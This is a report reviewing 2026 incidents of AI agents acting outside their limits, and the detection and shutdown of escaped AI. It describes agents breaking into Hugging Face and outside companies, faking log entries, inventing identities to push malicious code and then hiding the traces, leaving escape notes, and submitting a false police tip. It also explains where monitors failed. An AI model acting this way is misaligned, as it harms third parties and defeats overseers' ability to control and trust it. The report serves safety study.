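Monitoring might have stopped this early. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI has expanded the system since July, partly in response to this case. Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, they had an alert, a correct explanation of it and the power to stop the test, but they let it run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity that triggered a severe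 alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It looks less unusual given that in May, weeks before the attack, agents working on spreadsheets and protein data had started leaving messages and looking for ways onto the internet. OpenAI also concedes that in training at this scale, it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved as intended.

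### Rogue AI or careless testing?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term for an event that reveals a danger before it has done irreversible harm, and paused part of its training. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander argues that several ways of playing the event down miss the point, which is that a misaligned AI went rogue. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the incident showed "the highest level of autonomy" yet seen in a language model's hacking.

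People who see the breakout as a warning of AI takeover can point to agents that knew they were exceeding their task, organised themselves by the hundred and recovered from a clean-up within days. Most of this had not been seen before outside a laboratory. But the agents did not try to keep themselves running after the test, and they generated so much activity that they crashed a server, whereas an AI trying to take over would need to attract much less attention.

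Others see a failure of ordinary security. Alexander reports that some experts thought OpenAI had botched its test environment. OpenAI's own account contains plenty of evidence for this: one login for all the agents, a dismissed alert, and powerful keys left where any later agent could read them. But the agents also found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so software updates alone would not have stopped them. Several independent barriers might have stopped them, and OpenAI has since started to build these.

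Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, noted that OpenAI had disabled some guardrails for the test, so he considered the result disconcerting but "kind of an upper bound" on what could go wrong. He also called it a training exercise and not a real-life incident, but that is hard to accept because the servers and the stolen data belonged to another company.

OpenAI later measured how much its usual safeguards would have helped. Agents given the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task, which strongly supports Marcus's point. But a 100-fold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and the message board began with a single request for help. With so few agents, the group might never have formed, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents can't ignore the remaining 1%.

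Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* disputes the word "rogue", arguing that it hides a series of human decisions at OpenAI, which turned off the safety mechanisms, set tasks that had no answer, left a route to the internet and did not watch. The essay adds that "1,200 agents" sounds like a crowd of independent minds when it was essentially one model run 1,200 times, so their similar ideas are not surprising.

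Most of this is right, including the view of who is responsible, but the essay goes too far in claiming that OpenAI had turned off all of the safety mechanisms. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one that a company trains to comply with any request. The agents' instructions also limited them to the specified weakness, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading if it means they had a will of their own, but accurate if it means they knowingly did what the people in charge had ruled out.

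The event is just as serious even though nearly all the agents were the same model, because most copies that had the same opportunity to misbehave took it.

These readings are more compatible than the dispute between their supporters suggests. The agents got out because security was careless, and they tried to get out because of how they were trained. The disagreement is mostly about what happens next. The incident will look like a damaging security failure that companies learned from if better barriers and monitors keep pace with the models, and like an early warning of something worse if models learn to hide their activity before companies learn to monitor it.

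### Six days at OpenAI

Nearly everything we know about the agents' motives comes from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their data came from the last week. They had agreed not to assess the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for repair. Events in training before that period and the attack on OpenAI's network after it were also out of scope.

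The visits show how easily a short investigation can go wrong. The investigators first worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. After they had submitted two drafts, a check showed that these records covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. It was only then that they made one of their most important findings, that agents had succeeded in faking entries in their records.

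They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, for most of their reading, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. They could not question the internal research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

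OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

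Critics have focused on what OpenAI left out. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, and found its technical report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, but readers can't check whether their wording encouraged the agents to go further than they should have.

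The outside investigation did not cover a more troubling report about the weeks before the attack. Reuters, quoted by Platformer, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that an agent had left notes on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. One of these people also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the July attack. If the account of the notes is accurate, they are the closest thing in the affair to an agent planning an escape.

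## Other cases of agents acting outside their limits

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests and found that its models had broken into real organisations too. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents in one of its tests trying to deceive software developers.

In a few of the known cases, an agent got past a barrier, which is evidence that agents can defeat containment. In most, the agent used internet access that people had left open, by mistake or on purpose, so these cases mainly show what agents do when nothing stops them.

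### Getting past a barrier

In spring 2026, Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in a closed sandbox and told it to try to escape. It succeeded with what Anthropic called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email the model sent. The model then posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

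Because the model was following instructions when it broke out, the case is good evidence that it could escape but almost no evidence that it would try to without instructions. It did go beyond its task by posting about the escape unasked, but this publicised the escape rather than hiding it.

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an earlier case that is harder to classify. The team reports that during training, an agent called ROME connected to an outside computer and used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. When a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running commands. The brief account gives no figure for the computing power used or any money earned, and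 it is unclear whether the agent defeated a barrier or simply found that the network allowed outgoing connections.

Anthropic later checked its recent internal tests for breakouts and found none in those run inside its own sandbox software, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. Models had exploited mistakes in how people had set up the sandboxes, but had not compromised any outside systems by doing so. This suggests that good sandboxes still held, although a model that can exploit a setup mistake doesn't need to break the sandbox itself.

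### Doors left open by mistake

Anthropic's four most serious incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular began its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

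In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, much as in OpenAI's test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a made-up company that shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, it attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
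- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on the main public registry for the Python programming language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

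In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. SecurityWeek reported that the model had found its intended target unreachable and had repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but that the test gave it no way to stop.

These runs are weak evidence of whether Claude could have escaped from a closed sandbox. In the first three cases, it used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The runs do show how long an agent will keep going, since each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work and nobody stepped in.

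### Doors left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

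In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

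This is stronger evidence of an ability to deceive than anything in the Irregular cases, where Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. It also suggests that relying on people to catch such attempts is risky, since AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task contributed to the behaviour. In several runs, mistaken instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

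A third group of cases arose outside hacking tests. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives.

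Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, including a false tip to police, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their real-world impact minimal. Submitting the false tip took no special skill, and people had sent the model to random live websites with orders to do something there, so the tip is evidence of carelessness by both the model and the people who designed the exercise.

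### Whether the agents believed the targets were real

In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents had a fairly innocent explanation. It had told Claude that nothing was real, so Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

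By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from various points in the record of the run. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

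The newest model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model usually carried on when the researchers reran parts of its attack. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

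Here, models behaved badly while reasoning that they were in a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it has recognised one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise doubt about whether the surroundings were real could excuse any model's behaviour.

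Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. METR's confidence about early 2026 rested partly on monitors that could read such reasoning.

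None of these incidents shows a plan to escape. Each involved an agent working alone, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its assigned task.

### Copying and earning

No model is known to have copied its weights in any of these cases. Anthropic states that Claude did not do so in the three incidents it disclosed in July, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The closest case to self-replication was a handover between agents, like the one at OpenAI. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents, also started by AISI, found and used them.

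Two cases bear on whether an escaped agent could support itself financially. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and tried several ways of getting the money for one. All of them failed, and it succeeded only after finding a free service that didn't require a phone number. ROME's mining is closer to earning an income, but the team doesn't report that the agent spent anything or paid for its own computing. ROME also mined with its owner's chips and electricity, which would be the main cost for an escaped copy.

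### Who noticed, and how late

| Model and date | What it reached | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 | An outside computer, and chips meant for training | A firewall, then the training team | Not stated |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Outside organisations' systems | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About seven months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | The internet | The researcher, from the model's email | Not stated |
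| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, from April 2026 | Three organisations' systems | Anthropic, in its July review | Up to about three months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 July 2026 | A police website | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October | 81 days until the police knew |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 25–28 July 2026 | A public code-sharing site and real developers | AISI's security monitoring | Up to three days |

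AISI was quickest because an alarm went off when data left through an anonymity network, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. But the alarm was part of AISI's general security, and nobody had been watching the test itself.

In July, Anthropic contacted the two affected organisations it could reach, and neither had noticed anything. The police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. An incident of this kind may never be discovered if the developer doesn't look for it.

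### What the counts can show

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents, with seven runs in all, or about one per 69 million records.

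The rate fell about 3,000-fold without any change in how Claude behaved, because most of the added records came from situations where a break-in was unlikely. A useful rate would count only runs where the model had internet access and a reason to misuse it, and Anthropic hasn't published that rate.

In AISI's tests, every agent had internet access and the same kind of exercise. Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in 9 of 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is wide, at about 11% to 35%. It should be wider still, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The rate also applies only to a hard hacking exercise with the filters off. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Python package case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer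 models did so about 30% of the time.

Rates are far lower in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that monitors saw the model get around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses. But an agent may produce a thousand responses in one long run. If each response independently carried a 0.01% risk, nearly one in ten such runs would include at least one case.

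All of these counts are probably too low, because they include only what somebody searched for, recognised and chose to publish. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had made its own findings public, and it found the January case almost by accident. AISI has since reviewed about 40,000 records of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A company that has never made such a search will have fewer incidents to report than Anthropic, whatever its models have done. The cluster of reports between July and October 2026 is weak evidence that agents started behaving worse then, because that was also when people began to check.

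## How long an escaped agent could go unnoticed, and whether it could be shut down

Anthropic discovered its January break-in seven months late, and only because it had kept records of the test. An agent that had fully escaped would be running on other people's computers, and its developer would have no such records to search. Someone else would have to notice it, such as the owner of the machines, the cloud company renting them out, or a victim, though it isn't clearly anyone's job to look. They would have a fair chance of finding a frontier model, which needs scarce and expensive hardware, and could probably switch it off once they had found every copy. A small model spread across ordinary computers would be much harder to get rid of.

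### The traces of a large model

A frontier model's weights take up about a terabyte, so a company has a good chance of noticing them leave its network. A copy also needs a dozen or so data-centre chips to run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, so investigators would know where to start looking.

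The chips also cost money. A 500-billion-weight model needs thirteen H100s, which would cost about $19,000 a month if each rented for $2 an hour. A hundred copies would cost nearly $2 million a month. Those payments would leave records at the cloud company and perhaps at a bank. If the agent took the chips without paying, their owner would lose the use of hardware that could have earned the same amount.

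The bills would mostly help people who already suspected something, because a customer who spends $19,000 a month is not unusual for a large cloud company. A single copy would also use little hardware compared with training. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, one copy would occupy about 13.

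*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people outside the AI companies could detect an AI that had got out of control. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence and AI safety, and listed 12 kinds of trace such an AI might leave. The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run frontier models for customers, because an agent that relies on such a model must send a request for every step of its reasoning. Signs of an AI copying itself between servers would be just as valuable, but the researchers thought outsiders had little chance of seeing them unless a regulator gave them access to private data.

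Watching that traffic would work best against agents made of text files. It would be less useful against a copy with its own weights. The cloud company hosting that copy would be best placed to notice it. Bollinger and colleagues point out that cloud companies and model providers can see the most informative traces, but are not the organisations now looking for AI risks. They conclude that public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

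The paper's interviewees also recommended looking for a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack as skilled as a government's but with a trivial goal. Less than three weeks after the paper came out on 23 June 2026, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which closely fits that description.

### Smaller models, public weights and unwatched systems

Escaped agents will be harder to detect by their size as smaller models become more capable. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That computing power is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. If developers cut both by the same factor, the number of weights would fall by the square root of the total saving, which is a factor of about 1.7 to 8 a year. By this rough calculation,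 a model that fits on one chip would match today's thirteen-chip model in 15 months to five years.

An escaped agent is also harder to notice if its model's weights have been publicly released. Finding a model's weights on a stranger's server proves that something has gone wrong only if the weights are secret, because anyone may download public ones. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model is public and small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, stopping people from running it could be effectively impossible.

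Even when the weights are secret, nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone. After a shutdown, investigators could say only that they had found no more copies running. Ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves more as it runs. Barnett's argument here is technical and doesn't depend on his politics, though he does have a reason to stress what can't be undone, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

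All this assumes that somebody is looking for the agent. An agent hidden inside an AI company produces no unusual bill or large upload, so finding it depends on the company's own monitoring. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests in which its agents broke out. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. Scrutiny may therefore fall as agents improve and the need for it grows.

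### How long it has taken people to notice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February 2026, reported that models showing behaviours relevant to loss of control in laboratory tests typically failed in basic ways or were caught. The real incidents of 2026 took longer to discover. The table combines dates from OpenAI with those of the Anthropic and AISI cases.

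| What agents did | Time until somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Left messages on OpenAI's software server, from 12 May | About two weeks | The messages continued until the server crashed, 53 days after the first |
| Gained administrator rights on that server, 26 June | One day | Staff let the tests run, and the server crashed a week later |
| Broke into Hugging Face, 11 July | At most two days | Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI learned after nine days that they were its own |
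| Attacked OpenAI's network again, from 13 July | Six days | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert |
| Broke into outside systems during an Anthropic test, January | About seven months | The test was long over |
| Overstepped the limits of AISI's test, from 25 July | Up to three days | AISI ended every run within an hour |

At OpenAI, the delay after somebody noticed a problem was sometimes worse than the delay before. The message board stayed up for five weeks after it was discovered. Better detection would not have helped much, because the people who knew about the board did not tell those who could have acted.

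Few of these agents tried to hide from people. A capable agent that did try would probably go unnoticed for longer under the same conditions. The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. But the longest delays occurred in tests that nobody was watching closely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved their monitoring. An agent outside the company would also have to deal with server providers that expect payment.

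None of these agents was copying itself. If one had been, each extra day would have mattered more than the last. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become two in the three days that AISI took, eight in the nine days before OpenAI recognised its own agents, and about 200,000 in the 53 days before the server crashed. At thirteen chips each, that many copies of a frontier model would need 2.6 million data-centre chips, and people would notice chips being taken over long before the agents reached that number. Small models on ordinary devices would not face that limit.

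### How removal went with Conficker and Emotet

People have tried before to remove hostile software from computers worldwide. Conficker, a worm that attacked Microsoft Windows, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The worm joined millions of machines into a botnet, a network of infected computers that one person can control remotely.

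The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response to the Conficker worm. Each infected computer looked for new instructions at web addresses chosen from a list of 250 that changed daily. Software companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a voluntary working group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's author could use them. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 new addresses a day. The working group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort had kept the author from controlling the infected computers.

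Cleaning the infected computers went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million were still infected six years later, although the attackers had abandoned them. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but these had no visible effect. The infection seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers thought a botnet without a controller wasn't worth cleaning up.

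Emotet was a criminal business that broke into computers and sold the access to other gangs. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of its several hundred servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They redirected the infected computers to police servers, and in April they had the software uninstall itself from all the infected computers.

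In November, Emotet came back. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers it had already infected. Emotet was small at first, but a year later, after another pause of four months, ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reported that security researchers were seeing attacks on that scale. The police had removed the existing copies, but the gang could still make new ones and had other criminals to help spread them.

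A frontier model would probably be easier to remove than either of these, mainly because of the hardware it needs. The Conficker worm could live on almost any unrepaired Windows computer, and a home user might never notice it. Far fewer computers could host a frontier model, and because those machines earn money by the hour, their owners would have a strong reason to clean them. A small model is much more like a worm in this respect.

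In another respect, an AI agent would be harder to deal with than Conficker. Conficker needed its author's instructions to do anything new, so the working group could make it nearly harmless by blocking those instructions, without cleaning a single computer. An agent with its own weights could make its own plans, so cutting it off from whoever built it would achieve very little. Blocking would work better against an agent made of text files. Emotet's return suggests that in either case, any surviving copy of the agent, or a person who had kept one, could start the process again.

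### RAND's measures of last resort

The difficulty of a shutdown depends mostly on where the copies are running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a shutdown technically fairly simple if the AI runs only in data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure anyone could do it. They also suggest slowing the spread beforehand, such as through stronger identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites that offer paid work. Such checks stopped every model in the 2025 RepliBench tests, but they may not stop newer ones.

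RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has studied ways to counter a hypothetical AI that is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the US government. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked only at measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He left out cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better if people knew where the AI was.

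One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer assumes that the pulse from each explosion would be strong enough over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, some by a factor of ten, and data centres may be among the better protected. Nobody can find out how well it would work without doing it. The pulse could cripple the power grid and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

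A second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and coordinate. The internet has no single off switch because its designers built it to keep working after losing many of its parts. The US government would have to take control of many organisations at once, a lot of them abroad, or physically disconnect a large number of sites. Even then, some traffic would probably get through. Banks, emergency services and industry would lose a system they depend on. The copies would still be there when the internet came back, and people would have to hunt for them without it in the meantime.

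The last option is to release other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less collateral damage. Defenders could also run a hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could get for itself. But neither tool exists, and a hunter free enough to beat the rogue AI might itself escape human control. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 suggests that software can now adapt to each new machine, though the worm had no opponent.

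Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI reliably, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. His analysis is preliminary and has a single author, and nobody has tested the options on anything like a rogue AI. It also starts from a scenario in which almost everything has already gone wrong, so it provides little evidence about the chances of shutting down a much smaller escape, such as five copies at two hosting companies.

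Governments could also prepare for less extreme cases. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast, and thinks they could be in place soon with little political difficulty. If an AI is deliberately resisting, he proposes measures that escalate from isolating particular systems to shutting down power and other infrastructure. He insists that all restrictions stay in place until the threat is eliminated, because otherwise the AI could start again.

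Each of these plans depends on someone deciding that an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers agree in advance how to escalate an alarm and practise it, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a step towards this, but it covers only one company.

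RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, describes a key need to establish who was behind the attack, since that would shape how other countries responded. This could be slow, as it took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, even with both companies investigating.

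### Who could order a shutdown today

Nobody has authority over all the machines that an escaped agent might use. An AI company can turn off its own computers, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Police and courts can seize servers in their own country, and eight countries did this together against the Emotet botnet. The group fighting the Conficker worm had no official powers and had to persuade people to help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that "no party can enforce shutdown" once self-copying agents are loose across many organisations.

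In the United States, a decision to shut down networks or power would presumably go to the president, as it did in RAND's exercise. But it is unclear what the president could legally order private companies to do. Vermeer considers whether the government could gain control of enough network operators, but doesn't settle which law would allow it. Gruetzemacher thinks such drastic measures would need a national-security framework for authorising them. Lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act.

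According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". This listing doesn't settle who may order a shutdown, and a Chinese order would not bind a data centre in the United States.

In the first hours, whoever owned the machines would have to decide whether to shut the agents down. Hugging Face, for example, could shut them out of its own servers but could not stop them at OpenAI.

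## Thresholds in company policies and in law

The owner of the machines may have to act alone in the first hours, but AI companies and governments have already set some thresholds at which somebody must act. Companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do in tests, while lawmakers mostly look at what a model has done, and often at whether anyone was hurt. An agent that copied itself out of a company without harming anybody would trigger few of these rules.

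### An ability, a test and a consequence

A capability threshold needs a defined ability, a test for it, and something the company must do once a model passes. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had all three for self-replication. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model could reach ASL-3 by showing "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". The test was a short list of hacking and programming tasks, which a model passed if its average success rate reached 50%. Anthropic then had to pause unless it had stronger safeguards ready.

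Anthropic promised to repeat the tests whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It also meant to set the warning line low enough that a model crossing it would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. A model just below the line at one test would then be tested again after a fourfold increase, which left some margin. But that margin depended on a good estimate of the sixfold gap and on tests that revealed everything the model could do.

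A policy can require something milder than a halt when a model passes a threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the matching safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and it would decide for itself what was acceptable.

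### How well a company must protect the weights

A containment threshold is the counterpart of a capability threshold. It sets how well a company must protect a model's weights and test environments once the model reaches a given capability level. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provided the scale that many people now use for weight security, in which each level describes the attackers a company should be able to keep out.

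| Security level | Attackers the company should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

In February 2025, Google DeepMind linked its thresholds to this scale, recommending roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can do the research by itself. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard aims to stop most thieves but not the most capable states. When Anthropic first applied it, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the measures included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which hinder a model trying to copy itself out as well as a human thief.

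Eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. This was reasonable for human employees, some of whom need access to do their jobs. But an AI agent running on the company's chips is more like an insider than an outside attacker, so the change weakened the standard's protection against self-exfiltration.

Sandboxes have no comparable scale. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers sandboxing in training and in tests, but none of the three companies' early policies graded sandboxes by how capable a model they had to contain. Grading them is difficult because a company has to choose the sandbox for a hacking test before it knows how well the model can hack. The July breakout happened during such a test. It would be safer to assume that a new model is considerably better at hacking than the last one and build the sandbox for that.

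### How replication lost its place

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made autonomous replication a reason for stronger safeguards or a halt. By April 2025 all three had dropped or demoted it.

| Date | Company | Treatment of replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Early signs of it require ASL-3 safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | A model that can "survive and replicate in the wild", or self-exfiltrate, is at the "Critical" level, where development stops |
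| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | A critical level is the ability to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A checkpoint for general autonomy replaces the threshold |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | The autonomy level disappears, and levels for reasoning that could undermine human control are new |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replication moves to a list of research topics, with no set safeguards |

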